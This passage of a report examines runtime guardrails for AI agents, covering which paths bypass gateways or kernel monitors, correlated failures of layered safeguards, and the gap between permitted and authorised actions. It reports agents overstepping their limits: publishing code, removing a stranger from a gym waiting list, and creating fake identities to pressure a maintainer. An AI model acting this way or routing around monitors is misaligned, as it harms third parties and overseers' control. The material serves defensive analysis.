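A guardrail can check only the traffic that reaches it. Suppose the company runs its guardrail in a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. Calls to the payment tool go through the gateway, so a rule about account numbers can stop the £480 payment. But the script in the invoice-match skill runs on the company's own computer, and when it sends the vendor records to an unfamiliar web address, that traffic bypasses the gateway and the guardrail can't check it.

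### Which actions reach a guardrail

*guardscope*, a November 2026 paper, measures how much of an agent's activity passes through guardrails in different positions. It lists 15 paths from a model's decision to a real effect. They include tool calls to remote servers and to servers on the same machine, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, work passed to other agents, and jobs left for other software to run later.

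A path counts as checked if it crosses a point where the guardrail makes a decision. It counts as prevented if something else blocks it, such as a network setting that forbids unapproved connections. Otherwise it counts as bypassed. The paper works out the result for each path under eight placements:

| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | What the guardrail can examine |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | Nothing |
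| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Content of calls to those servers |
| Same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | Content of calls to those servers |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with the same block | 3, and 1 prevented | Content of calls to all tool servers |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session and content of gateway calls |
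| Rules engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Monitor in the operating system's kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and history of processes |

Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a monitor there can cover far more than a gateway. Its two gaps are work that stays entirely within the harness's memory and jobs handed to a scheduler, which the monitor can check only if they later trigger an event it tracks.

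Kernel records contain little about what an action means. If the invoice agent pays a supplier, the kernel's record might show that a program contacted the payment service, but not which account received the money. The record also doesn't identify the tool or the session, and it mixes the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs on the same machine. The harness's permission system covers fewer paths but has the account number and the amount.

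Even with every placement below the kernel in use at once, five paths would go unchecked. These are, broadly, operations that a tool performs directly inside the harness's process, traffic through a go-between program on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, processes that outlast the call that started them, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Of the other ten paths, guardrails would check five, a network block would stop one, and four would depend on the set-up, such as whether a second agent inherits the first one's controls. A company that adds a gateway to its permission system gets more detail about the calls it already checks, but the number of checked paths stays at five.

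The paper classified products mostly from their documentation, and gateways were the largest group. Only one guardrail, the open-source ActPlane, worked at the kernel level.

### What happened when researchers ran them

The paper also reports tests of all eight placements with real software, including a gateway from Microsoft. The test software replayed the same 15 actions each time, without a language model. Before each run, it sent an action that the guardrail had to refuse, to confirm that the guardrail was working. A guardrail can't log actions that never reach it, so a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its records with the guardrail's log.

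Together, the permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and blocked one of them, but it missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. On these figures, a company running all three controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

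ActPlane's result also shows that a product can detect less than its position in the kernel allows. A kernel monitor checks only the events its developers have connected it to, and the version tested had a documented gap for the kind of network message it missed. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

These runs used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis of how the systems work. The list of paths could also be incomplete. The researchers developed it in discussion with two AI models, and another team might have divided the paths differently or found one more. "Checked" means only that a control examined the action, whether or not the decision was correct, so the £480 payment would count as checked even if the gateway examined it and approved it.

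Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, tested how much the placement of a check affects what it detects. They built 190 short episodes from 38 rules for coding agents, such as a rule to run the tests before saving changes to the project's history. The agent broke the rule in 114 of them. Three kinds of check at the level of tool calls (a language model, text patterns and information-flow rules) detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while the paper's system, ActPlane, detected 77%. All of them performed about equally well when the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call, but the tool-level checks caught few or none of the violations that happened inside a script or another file that looked harmless.

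Zheng and colleagues designed both ActPlane and the mix of episodes, so the gap would be smaller in a real deployment with fewer indirect violations. Their survey of 64 software projects, whose instruction files contained 1,361 rules for agents, helps show how much a kernel monitor can do. About 29% of the rules concerned a single event, such as running one command, and 16% depended on earlier events. ActPlane is designed for these two groups, which make up less than half of the rules. Another 38% required someone or something to read a file's contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or tone.

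ActPlane's misses on a safety benchmark fit that pattern. Without ActPlane, an agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in the wording of a message or file, or the change happened inside a separate service that ActPlane did not monitor. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

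### Three controls against seven threats

A control can also fail because it looks for the wrong thing. The table sets the three controls against seven threats to a deployment like the invoice agent:

| Threat | Input filter | Vulnerability scanner | Runtime guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Partial: catches many familiar attacks, misses false facts | Partial: finds skills that would obey outside text, but not the text itself | Partial: can block the resulting action if a rule covers it |
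| Malicious component | Slight: may flag hostile descriptions or results | Partial: examines files before use, misses later changes and remote code | Partial: can block harmful calls that pass through it |
| Stolen credential | None: the thief need not send the agent any text | Slight: can find keys left in code, not their misuse | Slight: the thief can contact the service directly |
| Excessive access | None: does not examine permissions | Partial: lists powerful abilities, cannot tell which the job needs | Partial: can narrow access if someone sets the limits |
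| Harm from a series of allowed steps | None: the text may be harmless | Slight: can find some risky combinations of skills | Partial: needs a record of earlier steps and a rule about them |
| Honest mistake by the agent | None: no hostile text to find | Slight: test runs may reveal a recurring error | Partial: stops mistakes that break a rule |
| Agent in a role nobody approved | None: the requests look normal | None: the components may be sound | None: enforces the limits it has, whoever set them |

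No cell in the table is rated "full". Hostile text and malicious components are the best covered, since all three controls can help against them. In the lower rows, the guardrail is often the only control that helps much.

Of the security threats in the table, stolen credentials are the one the three controls cover least well. A thief who has the invoice agent's key can use it without going through the agent, which bypasses all three controls, so the service that accepts the key has to provide the defence. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and service, with a separate check on each request at the system it affects.

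An agent's access to data can cause harm even when a guardrail controls its final action. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A company might require a person to approve each reply before the agent sends it. This limits what the agent sends by email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

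Some evidence on mistakes comes from real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The model missed 17%, or about nine, of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which the agent had tried to do more than its user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change does not clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history.

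Anthropic calls these actions overeager, because the agent understood the goal but went too far. It treats honest mistakes separately, such as when an agent believes a shared system is only for testing. Those may be harder for a guardrail to catch, because the user did ask for the action and the agent is wrong about a fact about the system. The invoice agent made this kind of mistake when it paid twice after a reminder, and a rule can prevent that only if someone anticipates it.

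OpenAI also tells companies to test for two problems that the seven rows do not cover. One is agents that repeat actions until they disrupt a service, and the other is tampering with the controls or their logs. ActPlane's design addresses tampering by loading the most important rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add stricter rules for itself but cannot weaken the original ones.

### The arithmetic of two layers

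Every control misses some attacks, so companies use several and hope that one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the controls miss the same attacks.

Suppose, with invented rates, that an input filter misses 30% of attacks and a guardrail misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 3% of attacks get past both (0.3 × 0.1). But if the filter also misses every attack that the guardrail misses, 10% get past both, and the filter adds nothing to the guardrail's protection.

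Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With miss rates of 30% and 10%, a correlation of 0.25 more than doubles the joint miss rate, from 3% to 6.4%. The highest possible correlation for these rates is about 0.51, which gives the 10% joint miss rate in the example.

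*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three good reasons to expect some correlation between the controls' failures. An input that fools one model may also fool a judge from the same model family. Two classifiers may both fail on the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters. And when a trusted model is kept away from outside text, an attack can still reach it through its connection to the model that handles that text, which leaves only one working layer.

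Combining layers can increase false alarms, because any one layer can stop a task. If the filter wrongly stops 2% of harmless tasks and the guardrail 3%, together they stop between 3% and 5%. For false alarms, it is better if the two make the same mistakes, because the total is then closer to 3%.

### Measurements of joint failure

Researchers have begun to measure how often controls for agents fail together, though they have studied combinations of guardrails more than a filter paired with a guardrail. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran five checks on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a guardrail should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

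The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, or seven actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two judges did much worse as a pair. Each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%, or 29 actions, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent failures.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

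n = ln(P) ÷ ln(g)

The effective number of independent layers is n = ln P ÷ ln g, where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n is about 1.3 (ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105), so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The patterns and a judge together were equivalent to about two layers. Pairing a judge from OpenAI with one from DeepSeek also gave about 1.3 layers, so using judges from different companies did not make their misses independent.

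A layer's own detection rate was a poor guide to what it added to the combined system. Yang gave the patterns extra rules for cloud services, which cut their miss rate by a fifth, but the extra rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A company that compared products only by their separate detection rates would have paid for an improvement that did nothing for its combined system.

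The favourable result for patterns plus a judge needs some caution. Yang found no detectable correlation between the two, but had too little data to establish independence. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the same kind of pair fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The patterns alone missed 52.9% of one set of actions, mostly about cloud systems that the patterns did not cover. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could try to write an action that matches none of them.

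The results also depended on how Yang counted requests for human review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The right number for a company depends on how carefully its staff review the actions referred to them.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that staff may not read approval requests carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked through coding tasks with regular requests to approve commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands, and the automated check blocked 937. The check caught 800 that people approved, people caught six that the check allowed, and 110 got past both.

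The automated check alone missed 116 commands. Adding human review would have stopped only six of them, leaving 110, mainly because people caught too few commands. Correlated failures mattered less, since about 100 commands would have got through even if the two layers had failed independently. A second layer therefore has to be effective as well as different from the first.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. They also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A finance manager who reviews two unusual payments a day would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

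### When layers change each other's results

The arithmetic so far is valid only if each layer works the same way in combination as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around a chatbot. They tried to get harmful answers from it, using software that adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced.

They distinguish three questions that can sound alike: whether an attacker can get the same harmful answers past each safeguard using different prompts, whether a single prompt gets past two safeguards, and what an attacker can achieve against the whole system. A company needs to answer the third, and the answers to the first two don't reliably predict it.

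One safeguard, a model that classifies prompts and answers, was far stronger than the other six. Without it, those six together let through 57% of attacks. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, and tests of each safeguard separately had suggested that the six combined would let through 47%. Combining them therefore helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests implied. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

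With the strong classifier included, about 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for the classifier alone, a difference too small to mean much. When the researchers switched to a language model that rewrote its own prompts, attacks got past the classifier in 19% of attempts instead of 3%, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A company relying on the 3% figure would therefore have overestimated the protection its best layer provided.

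The combined system also refused more harmless prompts than the safeguards did separately. The researchers used a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When they tested each safeguard on its own, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one. The combined system refused 83%, including 23 prompts out of 100 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards had changed what the others received. For example, one added instructions to the chatbot and another sent it several altered copies of the prompt.

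The main test used Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model from 2023 with weak safety training, and the model had no tools. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to an agent built on a 2026 model, but the problem of interacting layers applies more widely. For instance, an input filter that cuts a suspicious passage out of an invoice could remove a detail that the guardrail later needs to check the payment.

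### Defence in depth and false confidence

Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several layers of protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers are adopting this strategy to limit the effects when a single safeguard fails. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security and organise their survey of defences around the same principle. They argue that protecting individual components cannot be enough, because many of an agent's risks come from how its parts work together.

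Layered controls can limit the damage from an attack that none of them detects. OpenAI describes a coding agent that finds an instruction in a project's files to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. Even if the agent obeys, the project's rules can block the unsafe change, and the agent has no authority to merge its work into the main version. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it does no further damage.

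Layers can also work from different information. Anthropic's coding agent uses a probe to scan tool results and a separate model to check actions. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly. An attacker has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that looks like something the user wanted.

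Tests of whole systems show that combining controls helps. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which includes an input filter and a check on the agent's reasoning, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. However, a single before-and-after comparison does not show how often the two parts failed on the same attack. Anthropic's combined system let through none of 720 attacks in an outside test in July 2026, but only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against its latest models without the extra checks, so the checks had few attacks left to stop.

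The objection is that several partial controls can look like one complete control. A company might multiply its vendors' miss rates, get a reassuringly small number and give the agent more access because of it. Yang's pairs of judges show that such a number can be far too low, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards. The number also leaves out any action that bypasses all the layers, such as the invoice-match script sending out the vendor records by a path that no guardrail covers.

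These experiments did not test whether companies take more risks once they have more layers of controls. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is only indirect evidence. Anthropic attributes the approvals to habit, and most of the requests are probably safe. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* as finding that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence of how well they work in real-world conditions is limited.

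A layer that works is still worth keeping, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that even a correlated safeguard helps if it blocks anything the others let through. But the product of the layers' separate miss rates should not be treated as the remaining risk. A company would do better to combine controls that work in different ways, such as fixed rules and a model, then test the whole system with attacks and count the harmless tasks it stops. It should also compare the guardrail's log with an independent record of what the agent did.

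Combining the filter, the scanner and the guardrail does not help catch an agent in a role nobody approved. Each one misses 100% of these cases, so the product of their miss rates is also 100%.

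## Why is a permitted action not always an authorised one?

An accounts clerk could set up an invoice agent in an afternoon. The clerk's login opens the mailbox, the vendor records and the payment system, so an agent that uses the login can reach all three. The agent might pay every supplier correctly for months. But if nobody with control over the company's money agreed to let software make payments, those payments are unauthorised even though the login permits them.

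An action is permitted if the system technically lets the agent do it, and authorised if a person or organisation entitled to decide has agreed to it. The two usually match, because companies set up their systems to allow the work they want. When the two differ, an action can pass every technical check even though nobody authorised it.

### Four questions about one action

To find out whether an agent should take an action, a company has to ask four separate questions:

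1. Can the agent do it? This depends on its tools, its skills and the systems it can reach.
2. Will the system let it? This depends on access rights and on the rules in any guardrail.
3. Is it part of the task or role that someone gave the agent? A task is a single request, such as paying this morning's invoice. A role is the standing job behind such requests, with a purpose, limits and a responsible owner.
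4. Did someone entitled to decide give the agent that role at all?

A clerk's agent can make payments, the payment system permits it to, and the clerk gave it the job of paying invoices. The payments are still unauthorised, because the clerk was not entitled to delegate that job.

OpenAI describes an invoice agent that learns the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Payments to this vendor are permitted, and the price is within the agent's limit. But the renewal is not authorised, because it is a new contract with legal consequences and the agent's task was to process invoices.

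An employee would probably recognise the subscription renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional payment software would stop because the renewal fits none of its rules. The agent, however, can correctly infer that renewing helps with its task. A guardrail that checks the account against the vendor record and the amount against a limit would let the payment through. A model that judges whether the payment serves the agent's goal might also approve it.

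| Question | Answer for the renewal | What the three controls can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do it? | Yes, it has a payment tool | A scanner can list many of the agent's abilities, and test attacks can reveal others |
| Will the system let it? | Yes, the vendor and price are allowed | A guardrail decides this for the calls it checks |
| Is it part of the task or role? | No, the task was to process invoices | A guardrail can enforce whatever part of the task someone has written as rules, and a model can estimate the rest; an input filter can stop some outsiders from changing the task |
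| Did someone entitled to decide give the agent that role? | Not for signing contracts | None of them can tell |

The controls examine the agent's text, components and behaviour, so they cannot show whether somebody at the company authorised the action.

OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. The agent can still process routine invoices, but the contract renewal needs approval from someone authorised to sign contracts.

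### How often agents go beyond their task

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measures how often agents do more than their users asked. Its 286 tasks are variations on simulations of 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the instruction does not cover. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no authority to post from the user's account. In one run, it published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix.

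The simulations deliberately let the agent take unauthorised actions, but every task can be completed without them. The results therefore depend on whether the agent keeps to its task.

The researchers ran every task with four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took an unauthorised action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

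These tasks come from cases where agents had already gone wrong, so the rate for everyday requests may well be lower. But the study counted only the actions on each task's list and would have missed any others. The tasks were also short, and a longer job would give an agent more chances to overstep.

An input filter would miss many of these actions because the input contains nothing malicious. Zhang and colleagues used 87 pairs of tasks to compare malicious injected instructions with ordinary pressures, which reached the agent through channels such as files, messages and its stored memory. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure.

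A guardrail that looks only for harmful actions would miss many cases too. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. For example, a user might ask an agent which emails to delete and find that it has already deleted some. If they were all promotions, the user has lost nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that the user meant to make.

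Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The simulated user refused any proposal outside the task, so agents could learn the limits by asking. But agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking itself reduced overstepping.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also exceed its authority because of who is giving the instructions. Security engineers call an agent a "confused deputy" when a less privileged party uses it to do something that party could not do alone. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice is attempting this, because the supplier cannot make payments from the company's account but the invoice agent can.

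The attack doesn't need hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and has broad access to change their files. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

The system allowed the deletion because the agent had the necessary permission, without checking whether the employee had it too. An input filter that looks for instructions the user did not give would find none, because the user asked for both actions. A scanner would be unlikely to flag the agent's file access, since the agent needs it to install patches.

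A guardrail could check the employee's own rights before the agent acts on each part of the request. This would stop the deletion, but it would not stop an IT manager who has the right to delete logs and wants to hide a mistake. The agencies therefore recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

The agencies' procurement scenario is another case of a confused deputy, in which an attacker uses a minor tool to exploit an agent's broad access. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's output, so the damage can spread. Detection is also delayed because the audit logs show the actions under a trusted agent's identity and so look legitimate. To expose the attack, the logs would also have to record whom the agent was acting for.

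### A test with open internet access

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, saw agents exceed their task on the live internet while it was testing how well they could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the results of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

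In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI deliberately permitted the agents to use the internet so that they could download tools. This access also let them create accounts, propose changes to public code and write to strangers. AISI had never authorised them to target anyone outside the test, but it had not told them to leave outsiders alone either, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

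In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats security controls to gain more access, from authority failures, in which it uses access it already has for something outside its task. Bhushan, who designs identity and authorisation systems, classes the AISI case as an authority failure because no agent escaped the isolated machines it ran on.

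In the most serious case, the agent used an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. GitHub also confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. An agent can therefore have its operator's permission to use a network and still break the rules of the services it reaches.

The case provides little evidence about input filters or guardrails in normal use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not say how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

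### The gym waiting list

In the Australian case, a man asked an OpenClaw agent to book him a gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system did not stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

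The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the incident on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. According to the notice, the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

The booking system permitted the cancellation in the sense that it accepted the request. But the user had asked only to move up the list, and as far as anyone has reported, the gym had never agreed that customers could remove each other. Even if the agent had asked the user first and he had said yes, it would have had no authority to remove the stranger, because the place was not the user's to give up.

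### Is a role only a policy that nobody has written down?

A guardrail developer could object that every case so far can be explained simply by a missing rule. If a role is just a set of rules about what an agent may do, then a company that writes better rules and enforces them on every action will permit only authorised actions.

The paper *Before the Tool Call* (March 2026) describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as an authorisation problem. It compares agents to early shared computers, which had no standard way to give users different access according to their roles. It proposes checking each tool call against a policy before the call runs.

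Much of the objection is right. A rule that payments must match a purchase order would have stopped the subscription renewal. A check on the employee's rights would have protected the firewall logs, and the gym could have let customers cancel only their own bookings. AISI is itself adding finer network controls to its tests, and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

Current products could also be much better. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares research proposals with five commercial agents from two companies, including Claude Cowork and Codex. The proposals often aim to enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement and to make policies easy to set. The commercial agents rarely emphasised either goal. *Before the Tool Call* cites an industry study in which only 37% of organisations had controls that tie an agent to a stated purpose.

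### Who may write the rules

Even a perfect guardrail enforces whatever rules someone gives it. The clerk who set up the invoice agent could write a careful policy with a payment limit, a list of suppliers and a check against purchase orders, and the guardrail would apply it without error. The agent's payments would still be unauthorised, because nobody with the authority to delegate them had done so, but the written policy would make them look official.

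The company could configure the guardrail to accept only rules that the finance director has approved. This is a sensible precaution and would stop the clerk, but the software checks only that the approval exists. Somebody first had to decide that the finance director may delegate payments and that this approval is the one that counts. If the company adds a rule about who may approve rules, somebody must also have had the authority to write that rule. The chain of approvals has to end with a decision by people, such as the company's board, that the software applies without checking.

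The gym case shows that a person cannot delegate authority they do not have. The user could have written a policy that allowed his agent to cancel any booking, but he had no authority to grant that permission, because only the gym could decide who may cancel a booking.

A credential doesn't prove that an action is authorised either. OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority". The clerk's login proves to the payment system that the clerk's account is in use, but not that the company has agreed to let an agent use it.

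### Purposes that rules cannot fully describe

The objection also assumes that somebody can write the role down completely. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether the user should have told his agent to book a class without hacking anything or kicking anyone off a waiting list. Hardly anyone would think to add that. People normally rely on the other person to understand the purpose of a request, and they mention only the limits that seem in doubt.

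Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of having people set limits in advance. Each of the 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

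One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for approval per person |
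|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| Decided on the actions a model referred | 54% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically.

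The choice of "ask" makes sense. The trip required the agent to book a ride to the airport but not to buy a lounge pass. Both count as spending money, so "allow" would have let both through and "never" would have blocked both. Participants needed a rule closer to "spend only what this trip requires", and applying it takes judgement about the trip.

Applying even a simple rule takes some interpretation. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 tools by their consequences. A "never" rule based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The participants did not face such errors, because Yan had fixed the categories beforehand.

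The study does not show that written policies are useless, because a company's specialists could write narrower rules than these participants did. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group with the model could be due to chance. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the rule-writing group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully random one.

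It is also debatable whether an action is still overreach once the user has approved it. Yan counts it as overreach because it was not part of the original task, but a traveller who sees the lounge pass and decides to buy it has arguably given the agent a new task. In a company, the answer depends on who approves the action. If an accounts clerk clicks "allow" on the subscription renewal, the renewal only appears to be authorised, unless the clerk has permission to sign contracts.

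### When the task changes

Suppose a company writes a good policy for its invoice agent in March. In June, the finance director decides to withhold payment from the stationery supplier over damaged goods. The supplier is still in the vendor records, its invoice matches the order, and the amount is under the limit. The guardrail allows the payment because the policy does not reflect the director's decision. Making the guardrail more accurate would not help, because it already applies its rules correctly.

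Permissions can go out of date in the same way. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on approvals granted at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Rechecking permissions before each action fixes this only if somebody updates the permissions when the agent's work changes.

A task can also change while the agent is working on it. The invoice agent's task grew when it found that a subscription it needed was about to lapse. OpenAI advises companies to have the agent pause at that point and request a decision, instead of quietly giving it broader access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

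Better guardrails can therefore do a lot to keep agents within their tasks, especially when a company updates the rules often and the agent asks when it is unsure. But someone with the authority to set the rules still has to write them and change them when the company's wishes change.

### The agencies' more cautious answer

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would avoid many of these problems by giving agents less to do. In their May 2026 guidance, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions to repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. An organisation should have safeguards to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones on its own.

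Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the recommendation for individuals in its notice on the gym case. It added that a person should review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that could affect other users.

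This approach limits the damage if someone gives an agent a role without the authority to do so, though it does not settle who has that authority. It also does not require anyone to predict every way an agent might misread its purpose. However, companies would have to give up many of the uses that make agents attractive, including some that would have gone well.

It can also be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, but the user had no obvious way of knowing that the booking system would let his agent remove other people. OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before another independent decision is needed. By this measure, risk depends on what the agent can access as well as on what its user asks for.

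The most serious action the invoice agent can complete is a payment, which may be difficult to reverse. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, it should not submit payments, though it could match invoices to orders and prepare each payment for an employee to submit. OpenAI, which sells agents, would let it pay routine invoices and require approval for anything new. The stricter arrangement saves the company less time but prevents more kinds of mistake. Someone with authority over the company's accounts has to choose between them, and the clerk who set up the agent lacks that authority.

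## How can an organisation grant, limit and withdraw an agent's role?

Suppose the finance director, who has authority over the company's accounts, decides that the invoice agent may pay routine bills. The decision takes effect only when it is recorded in the payment system. If the director later reverses the decision, the agent can keep paying bills until someone changes that record. Companies have long used identity and access systems to turn such decisions into permissions for employees, and standards bodies are now adapting those systems to agents.

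### Identity, authentication, authorisation and delegation

An agent's identity is the name, with any attached details, that distinguishes it from every other user and program. Authentication is proof, usually with a cryptographic key, that the sender of a request holds that identity. Authorisation is the decision about what the authenticated party may do. Delegation means one party gives another some of its authority, as when an employee asks the agent to pay a bill.

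Identifying an agent and establishing its authority are separate tasks. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person granted it.

In technical standards, "authorisation" usually means a decision the system makes from its records, rather than the agreement of someone entitled to decide.

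### A borrowed account or an identity of its own

The clerk's method, giving the agent a person's login, is common because it is quick. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three problems with it. The payment log shows the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent made the payment, so the company cannot prove which of them did. The agent can also reach everything the clerk can. To shut the agent out, the company has to change the clerk's password. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's user account has the same problems.

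An API key lets the agent act without using the clerk's name, but it does not prove who is calling because keys are easy to copy. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

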